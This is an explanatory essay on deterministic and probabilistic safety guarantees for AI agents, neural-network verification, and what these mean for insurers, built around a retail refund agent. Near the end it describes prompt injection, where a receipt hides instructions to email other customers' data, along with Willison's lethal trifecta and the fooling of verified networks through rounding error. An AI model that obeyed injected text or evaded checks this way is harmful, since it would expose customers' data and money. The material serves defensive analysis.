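# Deterministic and Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for AI Systems, and What They Mean for Insurance

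## What a safety guarantee claims and what an insurer needs to know

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by evidence, that the system will follow a stated rule. A deterministic guarantee is a claim that the rule holds in every case within a stated set, provided that certain assumptions are true. A probabilistic guarantee is a claim that the system breaks the rule at no more than a stated rate, with a confidence level for the method that produced the rate. Insurers have an interest in both because businesses now let AI systems take actions that cost money when they go wrong, and businesses commonly insure against that sort of risk.

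A retailer might use an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (software trained on a lot of text that writes its replies piece by piece) that can also take actions. The retailer's agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and can tell the shop's payment system to send money back. The retailer wants it never to refund more than $500 and to make wrong decisions in at most 1% of cases. Refunds are a realistic source of trouble. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by about three dozen people from insurers, AI companies and universities, puts that case first in a list of AI losses that grow larger over time.

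### Properties, specifications and operating conditions

Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop found no single concise definition of a "safe" AI system. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), distinguishes safety of the system's states (for example, a car never exceeds the speed limit), safety against adversaries, and safety as the people around the system perceive it.

Computer scientists use the term "safety property" more narrowly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a study of software checks on AI agents, gives the usual definition. A rule is a safety property if every run of the system that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the rule. "Never refunds more than $500" is a safety property, because once the agent refunds $501, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation"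 is not, because however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation could still come. A check that can only allow or block each payment before it leaves cannot enforce the confirmation rule. It cannot recall a payment after it has been sent, and blocking every payment would also stop those that would have been confirmed.

A specification is the precise statement of the property, and writing one usually takes more care than people expect. Suppose a customer asks for $300 in the morning and another $300 in the afternoon. If the $500 rule applies to each refund, the agent may pay both. Ray's own example is a stricter rule, under which the total sent to any one recipient in a day must stay within a cap c. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and before a new transfer v it tests whether

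spent + v ≤ c.

With c at $500, the afternoon refund fails the test. Either rule is a good specification, but guaranteeing one does not guarantee the other. A retailer that wanted to limit the daily total but bought the per-refund guarantee has paid out $600 without any breach of that guarantee.

The operating conditions are the inputs, users and surroundings the claim covers. For the refund agent, they might be text conversations about the retailer's own orders, with every payment in US dollars. Under those conditions, a check that compares the refund amount with 500 and ignores the currency is sound. If the retailer opens a British branch, the check will let through a refund of £500, which is worth more than $500.

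### The deterministic guarantee

With f for the system, X for the set of inputs in the operating conditions, A for the assumptions and φ for the specification, a deterministic guarantee has this form:

If A is true, then for all x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

For the refund agent, X contains every conversation a customer could have with it, including hostile ones, f(x) is what the agent pays, and φ is the cap. Testing cannot establish such a claim, because nobody can run every conversation, but a gate can. The gate is ordinary code between the agent and the payment system that applies the test above to each proposed refund. Ray proves that a gate of this type can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted beginnings a simple rule-following program can recognise. Half of the proof is easy to follow. A run can violate a safety property only by taking a particular bad step. The gate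 keeps track of the run and refuses that step, so the property holds for any sequence of proposals, regardless of the quality of the language model.

The theorem protects the retailer only if its assumptions hold. Every payment has to pass through the gate, the gate has to read the same amount that the payment system sends, and the clock that marks off the days has to be right. If a developer later gives the agent a second route to the payment system, such as a tool for issuing gift cards, the theorem is still true but no longer protects the retailer.

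An agent that refuses every refund would satisfy the cap too, so a safety guarantee alone does not ensure that the agent is useful. Ray therefore also requires what he calls transparency, meaning that the gate must never block or alter any action in a run that complies with the rule.

### The probabilistic guarantee

The target "wrong in at most 1% of cases" can't be handled this way, because whether a customer was owed a refund depends on the complaint, perhaps on a photograph of a broken lamp, and on a reading of the shop's terms. Ray makes the same distinction between spending caps, which code can check exactly, and rules such as "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient", where only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal information. To check the 1% target, the retailer has to sample conversations, have people decide which refunds were right, and count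 the errors.

Such a count supports a claim of this form:

P(φ fails on x, with x drawn from D) ≤ δ, with confidence 1 − α.

D is a distribution, meaning the mix of cases in the proportions in which they occur. Here it is the mix of conversations that the retailer's customers start. The left-hand side is the failure probability, and δ is its upper limit, here 0.01. The confidence level 1 − α might be 95%.

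The failure probability depends on the agent and its customers, and further testing doesn't change it. Confidence describes the testing procedure. If the retailer repeated the test many times with fresh samples, a 95% method would produce a correct ceiling on the failure probability in at least 95% of the repeats. People often confuse the two numbers, but 95% confidence does not mean the agent is right 95% of the time. A retailer could have 99.9% confidence that its agent errs in no more than a fifth of cases, and the agent might still make far too many errors.

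An insurer has reason to keep the failure-rate ceiling and the confidence level separate. If it covers a hundred retailers, each with a correctly calculated ceiling of 1% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, as many as five of them, on average, could have a true failure rate above 1% even if nobody made a mistake, and the insurer cannot tell which ones.

It also matters whether a guarantee applies to one decision or to many. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong decision in a hundred is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the same 1% error rate, an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a year and makes one decision in each will make around a thousand wrong decisions and still meet a 1% target.

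Some guarantees combine the two numbers into one. Ray describes a certificate for gates that rely on a fallible judge. It bounds the chance of an unsafe run at δ, averaged over both the examples used to set the gate's threshold and the later cases. The certificate requires the harmful examples used for tuning to be statistically interchangeable with the harmful proposals that arrive later, which an attacker will try to prevent. A gate can also satisfy the certificate by blocking everything, which makes it useless. Ray tried 23 models as judges, and at a target of 5% none could meet it any other way. His test set had just 35 harmful instructions, split in half for tuning, and with so few examples any judge, however good, would probably have had to block everything. At a target of 10%, one judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, let very few harmful instructions through but blocked 78% of the harmless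 requests.

A measured improvement in safety is neither a deterministic nor a probabilistic guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a monitor called ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in tests on household agents, which still completed 80.4% of their tasks. That is a good result, but an insurer setting a premium would want to know the rate of unsafe behaviour before the cut, and the monitor was tested in only two fields of use.

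### Deterministic systems are a different matter

When "deterministic" describes a system rather than a guarantee, it means that the same input always produces the same output. Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, but an operator can in principle switch the randomness off.

Removing an agent's randomness gives no safety guarantee. A refund agent without randomness might refuse every complaint written in Portuguese, or pay twice whenever an order number starts with a zero. Because it would do so every time, investigators could reproduce the fault, but this consistency gives no information about untested inputs. Conversely, an agent that words every reply differently and proposes $90 on one run and $9,000 on the next will never pay out more than the cap as long as the gate stands in front of the payment system.

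Writers on AI agents sometimes blur this distinction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training a model to behave lowers the chance of a violation but cannot guarantee that there will be none, because language models are "inherently probabilistic". The conclusion is right, but randomness is at best half of the reason. Without it there would still be no guarantee, because there are far too many possible inputs to check and nobody has written "this refund was due" as a formula. Trout and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary business software, which they call typically deterministic. The other difference they mention is a stronger basis for the contrast, since business software has a bounded job while agents take open-ended instructions.

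A rule worded as absolute may still be enforced only probabilistically. The retailer could write "never refund more than $500" into the agent's instructions, but the agent might still break the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends against it wherever a hard mechanism is available, though it accepts that vague rules, such as one against flattering the user, can only be enforced statistically. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5 was given the policy and still showed violation rates of 14.77% and 13.16% on two sets of test cases. If a rule is enforced only through the prompt, someone has to measure how often the agent breaks it.

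### How insurance works

Suppose that each of 1,000 retailers independently has a 1% chance, in any year, of a $100,000 loss caused by its agent. A retailer will usually lose nothing, but a single loss might close it. If all the retailers pay into a common fund that covers these losses, the fund should expect ten losses a year, or $1 million, which comes to $1,000 per retailer. Each retailer then has a modest, predictable bill instead of a small chance of ruin. Some years will bring seven losses and some thirteen, but fifty is practically out of the question. With 100,000 retailers, the fund would expect 1,000 losses a year, give or take about 32, or 3%. By the law of large numbers, the average loss per member settles towards the expected loss as the number of independent, similar risks in a pool grows.

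The $1,000 is the pure premium, the expected loss on one policy. The insurer adds a loading to it. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides this into an expense loading for the cost of running the business and safety loadings for process risk and parameter risk. Process risk is the ordinary variation in losses from year to year, such as seven in one year and thirteen in another. Parameter risk is the possibility that the 1% estimate is wrong. A bigger pool reduces process risk but does little for parameter risk, because if the true rate is 2%, every premium the insurer has charged contains the same error.

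The split matches the two numbers in a probabilistic guarantee fairly closely. The insurer uses the failure probability to calculate the pure premium. The confidence level, along with the amount of testing behind it, helps determine how much the insurer should add in case the estimate is off. An insurer told that a system is "99% safe" without a confidence level lacks a number it needs to decide how much to add.

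Insurers also hold capital, money beyond the premiums, to pay claims in a bad year. How much they need depends on the spread of losses as well as the average. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $100 million loss has the same $1,000 expected cost as the retailer's risk, but one such loss would be many times the whole pool's premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that, for AI agents generally, higher variance at the same expected loss requires a larger capital buffer and makes cover more expensive. When the largest losses are far greater than the rest, they argue, adding policies increases exposure faster than premiums.

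Two contract terms limit how much of a loss the insurer pays. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $5,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, a retailer that loses $100,000 bears the first $5,000, receives $50,000 and bears the remaining $45,000. Insurers rely on these terms when they know little about a risk. Biener and colleagues found that insurers unsure of the average cyber loss set such high deductibles and low limits that the policies were of little value to buyers.

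Together, the refund agent's two guarantees limit how much it can be expected to refund wrongly. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, errs in at most 1% of them (the limit from the sample) and can never pay out more than $500 on any one (the limit set by the gate), then the expected sum it wrongly refunds is at most 100,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $500,000 a year. The calculation leaves out customers the agent wrongly turned away and promises like the one Air Canada's chatbot made, neither of which the cap limits.

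### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones, and scholars have since applied them to many new risks. Biener and colleagues list nine criteria, of which five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are independent of each other, and the insurer can estimate their probability | One faulty model update could hit every retailer on the same day |
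| Maximum possible loss | The worst single event does not threaten the insurer's solvency | The cap bounds a refund but not a lawsuit |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Mostly small sums |
| Loss exposure | Enough loss events occur each year | Many conversations, so many errors to count |
| Information asymmetry | Bad risks do not crowd in, and cover does not make buyers careless | The retailer has seen its own test results and the insurer may not have |
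| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs with a return, and buyers can afford it | A premium above the likely losses by a wide margin finds no takers |
| Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable | A $10,000 limit is little comfort against a class action |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values and gives no incentive to crime | No payment for a retailer that told the agent to cheat customers |
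| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover and is reasonably stable | Rules on who answers for an agent's promises should not shift every year |

The number of criteria varies slightly between versions of the list. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute eight to Berliner, leaving out legal restrictions, and condense them into six. One of the six, "assessability of probability and severity", is about the closest any version comes to requiring a guarantee. They also single out the market's reliance on a few underlying models as the new difficulty AI poses for meeting the criteria.

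### Why certainty is not a criterion

Insurance depends on uncertainty about whether a loss will happen, and no version of the list requires the loss to be impossible or even unlikely. Let p be the chance of the $100,000 loss, so that the pure premium is p × $100,000. Cover makes sense only somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 0 there is no loss to cover. At p = 1 the pure premium is the full $100,000, so with the loading added the retailer would pay more than it could ever collect, and the loss would fail the randomness criterion.

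The uncertainty need not come from true randomness. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) leaves open whether absolute certainty or uncertainty exists, but points out that a computing machine can produce a sequence of signs that no simpler machine can tell apart from a random one. The refund agent with its randomness switched off is a similar case. Certain conversations will always cause it to make a mistake, but neither the retailer nor the insurer knows which conversations those are or when a customer will start one, so the loss is accidental from their point of view.

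Insurers sell cover against uncertainty about whether a particular retailer will suffer a loss this year. They charge extra for uncertainty about the loss rate itself, called parameter risk, or decline to cover it. An agent with a well-measured error rate of 3% may therefore be easier to insure than one whose rate is known only to be between 0.1% and 2%, even though the second agent errs less often.

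A deterministic guarantee also leaves some risk to insure. If the cap holds whenever the assumptions A are true, the chance of a breach is at most the chance that some part of A is false, for example because the gate has a bug or a route to the payment system was forgotten. That chance is presumably small, but the proof does not show how small, so an insurer pricing cover for a breach would have to estimate it from other evidence.

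Insurers would usually look to past claims for evidence. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that closed claim histories, the records of claims insurers have settled, do not yet exist for AI agents, so insurers have to rely more on proofs and test results than they would in fire or motor insurance. They do not need certainty from that evidence. The open question is which features of a guarantee they can use: the upper bound on the failure rate, the confidence in that bound, how closely test conditions match real customers, the size of the loss when the rule is broken, or the probability that it is broken for many policyholders at once.

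## Mathematical proofs about neural networks and what they assume

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so people can in principle prove things about its output. Ray's proof about the payment gate avoids the language model altogether. Proving something about the network itself is much harder, and researchers have written programs called verifiers to attempt it. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that breaks it.

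### A proof by interval bounds

Suppose the retailer adds a tiny network that picks out refunds for a person to review. The input x₁ is the refund divided by $500, and x₂ is the age of the customer's account in decades. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns a negative number into 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. A refund goes to review when y is above 0. The retailer wants to be sure that every refund of $200 to $300 on an account between one and three years old goes to review, so x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

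Interval bounds extend these ranges through the calculation one step at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and since ReLU replaces negative values with 0, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. Taking the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ gives a lower bound on y of 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. So y is at least 0.1 for every refund in the set, which proves the property without testing any refunds.

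The true minimum of y is 0.2, for a $200 refund on a three-year-old account. The method gave a lower figure because it keeps a range for each number but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. On a three-year-old account, h₁ falls to 0.1 only if the refund is $200, and h₂ reaches 0.1 only if the refund is $300. The interval calculation combines these two values even though no single refund produces both.

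The claim that y is above 0.15 is therefore true, but interval bounds can't prove it. They also give no proof of the false claim that y is above 0.25.

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown," the retailer still doesn't know whether the network is safe.

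Sampling errs in the opposite direction. If the retailer tried a thousand refunds and took the smallest y, the result would be 0.2 or slightly more, so a false property could look true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant called SobolBox that works in roughly this way. Its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A buyer who hears that a network is "verified" should ask which kind of method produced the result.

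### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier can close the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.8, then h₂ is 0 and y is at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.8, then x₁ must be above 0.5, because x₂ is at most 0.3. That puts h₁ above 0.2, and since h₂ is at most 0.1, y is above 0.3. Every refund falls under one of these cases, so y is always at least 0.2, which proves "y is above 0.15".

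The example needed only one split because h₁ is positive throughout the set, so only the second ReLU can be either on or off. With n undecided ReLUs there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle for general-purpose solvers.

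*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids much of the splitting and remains sound and complete. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the solver handles the network's weighted sums first and the ReLUs only as needed, so it can often ignore many of them. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

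Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, if each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. A network that adds up one such unit for each clause of a long formula outputs the number of false clauses. Proving that this output is at least 1 for all true-or-false inputs is the same as proving that nothing can satisfy the formula, which is a famously hard problem.

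### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The standard test has 186 questions about them. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186. They proved the property in question in 139 cases and found a situation in which the network violated it in the other 47. The violations are perhaps the more useful result for anyone considering relying on such a network.

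*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, the competition had eleven teams and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines a tighter relative of interval bounds with case splitting, and runs on graphics processors. A deliberately simple tool that uses similar bounds without splitting answered 46% of the questions.

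The table gives the winner's results on seven benchmarks. Parameters are the learned numbers in a network.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | Plans power generation for a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
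| VGGNet16 | Recognises images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Recognises images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT | Recognises images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many units the chosen inputs leave undecided and how hard its operations are to bound. The winner settled every question about a network of 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 open on networks about two thousand times smaller. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network inside language models, also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ViT networks had only two or three layers,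 and their designers had simplified them further to make verification feasible.

The sets of inputs are also small. Most of the image questions are about whether a network gives the same answer when someone slightly changes the pixels of one photograph, and a proof for that photograph does not cover other photographs.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University did so for six image classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04% as correct under any change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values. For a network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Of the 60,000 checks, 5% still exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

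Of the benchmarks in the table, safeNLP comes closest to the retailer's problem because it is about chatbots. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier then takes as input. The proof covers only the classifier, and nobody has verified the language model. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers, and the verifier checked every point in the box. A customer's rewording could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

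### BEAVER and the probability of a bad reply

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the competition, and it chooses its words partly at random. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois released *BEAVER*, a verifier that calculates limits on the probability that a model's reply to a single, fixed prompt breaks a rule (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025).

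Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies and always explores the most probable unfinished branch next.

Suppose the rule is that the retailer's agent must not reveal another customer's email address. After a hostile prompt, the model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with "Sure" with probability 0.3, and with something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry" it stops with probability 0.9, so the harmless reply "Sorry" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. After "Sure" it gives out an address with probability 0.5, so replies that break the rule have a total probability of at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The remaining 0.31 is unexplored. The failure probability therefore lies between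 0.15, if all the unexplored replies are harmless, and 0.46, if all of them break the rule. Finding these bounds requires computing the model's next-token probabilities only three times.

These limits are deterministic, although the quantity they enclose is a probability. They come from adding up probabilities, not from a sample, so they need no confidence level and are valid whenever the user stops the search. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that explores one branch at a time can reach a given level of detail in fewer steps.

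BEAVER tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. It counted a prompt as risky if the chance of a rule-breaking reply was above 10%, and as safe otherwise. On toxic language, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while a method that drew random replies certified 52 and used more than three times the computation. On insecure code, BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model, and certified at most 59 as safe.

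An insurer could use a number like this more readily than a proof about pixels, but would need to know what it covers. The replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, a sentence or two, and longer replies require more computation. The requests included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the results describe a model under attack rather than in ordinary use. The method also needs the model's own probabilities, which the developer has but a retailer renting the model through an online service usually doesn't. An automated check determines whether a reply breaks the rule. For toxic language, this was a classifier called Detoxify, so the limits apply to the probability that Detoxify flags a reply.

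To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a large collection of attacks and ran BEAVER on each. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the attacks in the privacy collection were risky. This claim about the collection is statistical, although the result for each prompt is deterministic.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advice a network gives, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the aircraft move and what the pilots do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues, proposes a way to extend proofs to what happens in the world. It uses three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are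 acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, took up the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. Under the programme's original plan, a very large general-purpose model would help people write the world model and find the proofs. The product would be a narrower system for a particular job, in a field such as energy, with a proof attached. The plan did not involve proving things about the general-purpose model itself.

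The competition contains small versions of the scheme. In one benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tools try to prove or disprove that a neural network controller keeps a four-rotor drone stable from anywhere in a given region. Two tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The world model in these proofs is a small neural network trained to approximate the motion of a drone in two dimensions. If a real drone moves differently, say because of a worn rotor, the proofs don't apply to it.

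Critics of the proposal focus on its dependence on a world model. Only measurement can show whether that model is right, because a proof only establishes what follows from it. People are also far harder to model accurately than a drone. The power-grid benchmark shows that accurate modeling is difficult even where the physics is well understood. Its designers vary electricity demand to test whether the neural network's plan still respects the grid's limits, but they acknowledge that their variations don't exactly match physical laws.

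A proof also depends on its specification being right. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, since these usually can't be written as a formula. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by a large group of AI scientists, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof settles only verification, so it would not reveal that the retailer needed a daily refund cap instead of a per-refund one.

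Supporters have reasonable replies. A world model needn't be exact if it errs on the cautious side, for instance by allowing for stronger winds than a drone will meet. It can include probabilities where people are unsure. The system can use sensors to detect when events depart from the model, then switch control to a simple backup. The specification can leave out most of human ethics and list a few things that must not happen. If an AI system writes the proof, a much smaller program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI.

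These replies are persuasive for a drone, an aircraft or a power grid, where engineers have measured the physics for decades and can state what counts as a disaster. They help much less with an agent that talks to the public, because a cautious model of what customers might type has to allow for any text, and nobody has a formula that defines a misleading answer. For the retailer's agent, the idea is practical at the payment gate, where the world model needs only a few facts about how money leaves the company.

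### How verified systems fail

When a verified system fails, the cause is usually a false premise, not a wrong step in the proof. Most verifiers assume, for instance, that arithmetic is exact, but computers round. In the refund example, y is provably never below 0.2 under exact arithmetic, and it equals 0.2 for a $200 refund on a three-year-old account. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers stores 0.3 as about 0.30000001, so it computes y for this refund as about 0.19999999.

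Someone can deliberately search for cases where this small rounding difference matters. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took a network for which a complete verifier had certified certain images as safe from tampering, and found altered images that still fooled the network. They also showed how to build networks that lead an incomplete verifier to a wrong answer. Some developers have since taken rounding into account. The French tool PyRAT, for example, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

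The competition's organisers had to change the rules because of rounding. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. One tool could then prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it, and the judges could in principle have marked both answers correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated set, and they do not count near misses against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network.

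Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. To expose wrong answers, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using much the same technique that shows why verification is hard. The α,β-CROWN team submitted a test with hidden counterexamples, and its own tool gave its only wrong answer of the year on that test. The judges detected no wrong answers from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with code written by the AI model Claude.

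Wrong answers are hard to detect because nobody knows the correct answer to most questions. The judges mark a claimed proof wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner claimed 123. The designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof was unlikely to be caught there, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. ACT may have been the best tool on this benchmark, but its score is poor evidence of that.

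Proofs about conventional software have a longer record than proofs about neural networks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers and that their developers had proved correct. They found bugs that crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most occurred where verified code met an unverified component, because of a false assumption about that component. For the refund gate, the equivalent would be a false assumption about how the payment system interprets an amount.

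### The bound by assumption failure

The rule that a breach is no likelier than a false assumption takes only a few lines to derive. Let V be the event that the system breaks the rule during a year, and let A be the event that every assumption of the proof is true for that year. The proof establishes that if A happens, V does not. So V can happen only when A fails, and

P(V) ≤ P(not A).

If A consists of several assumptions A₁ to Aₖ, the chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

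P(V) ≤ P(not A₁) + … + P(not Aₖ).

The chance of a breach is at most the sum of the chances of the individual failures, whether or not those failures are independent. Suppose the retailer puts the chance of a bug in the gate at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that someone has left another route to the payment system open at 1 in 500, and the chance of a faulty clock at 1 in 10,000. The chance of a breach is then at most 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0001, or 0.31% a year. These figures are invented, and a real retailer would struggle to justify its own estimates.

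The limit can be far too high. A forgotten route does no harm in a year when the agent never uses it to overpay. But attackers look for such routes, and once one finds it, a breach is almost certain.

A similar formula covers guarantees that allow a small failure probability δ even when the assumptions hold:

P(V) ≤ δ + P(not A).

If a certificate gives a δ of one in a billion and the chance of a false assumption is one in a thousand, the two add up to about one in a thousand. Further work on the proof would reduce δ but barely change the total.

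The competition offers some evidence about the assumption that the verifier is right. One entrant, Agate, had a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, and the judges rejected 955 of its answers. The judges accepted 24,126 answers from the other twelve tools and rejected 180, or 0.7%. Five of the twelve had no answers rejected, and one had 4% rejected. The 0.7% may overstate the problem because it includes missing or faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs. It may also be too low, because a false proof counts as accepted if no rival refuted it. The figure is a rough guide to research software on test questions, and a company's verifier could do better or worse on the company's own network.

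The organisers would eventually like every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. The proof would then rely on the correctness of a small checker instead of a large verifier, which should make this assumption less likely to fail. No competition can produce a similar figure for the specification or the world model, because the organisers take both as given.

False assumptions in a proof are harder to detect than ordinary errors. If an agent errs in 1% of conversations, the retailer can count the mistakes within a week. A false assumption may have no effect for years and then let through every payment an attacker requests, so a year without a breach is weak evidence that the assumptions are true. An insurer has to estimate the chance that they are true from inspections and the record of similar systems. It can use the proof's list of assumptions to decide what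 to inspect.

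## Hard limits on what an AI agent can do

The payment gate in front of the retailer's refund agent is a hard limit, a rule that ordinary code or hardware enforces outside the language model. Nothing the model writes can change it. Developers can also use permissions to restrict which tools and records the agent can reach, a spending cap to limit the money it can move, and an approval step to hold an action until a person agrees to it. They can keep untrusted data separate from commands, so that the text an agent reads cannot determine its actions. This separation is the hardest of these limits to arrange, because a language model receives its instructions, the customer's message and any attached document as one run of text.

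A limit also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into access rules and blocks every action if its checker hits an error. The paper also reports that, in field testing, people who wrote rules for high-stakes settings tended to make them too strict, which made the agent much less useful and led developers to switch the protection off. An insurer that makes such a limit a condition of cover would want to know whether it is still running six months later.

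### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

If a customer attaches a receipt to a complaint, and the receipt's small print contains an instruction to email other customers' order details to an outside address, a language model may well follow it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from those in a stranger's document. He coined the name "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

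Willison's trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into stealing data. The retailer's agent has all three if it can look up orders, read attachments and send email. Removing any one would stop this kind of theft, but blocking outside communication takes more than deleting the email tool, because stolen data can also get out when an image loads from a web address or the customer clicks a link.

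An attacker can steal money through an agent without the full trifecta, because untrusted text and a payment tool are enough. It is still useful for insurers to ask about the trifecta, which Leung and colleagues class as a risk to address with controls before insuring it.

Vendors sell filters that try to spot injected instructions, often with another AI model. Willison observes that they tend to claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade", and that malicious instructions can take endless forms. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

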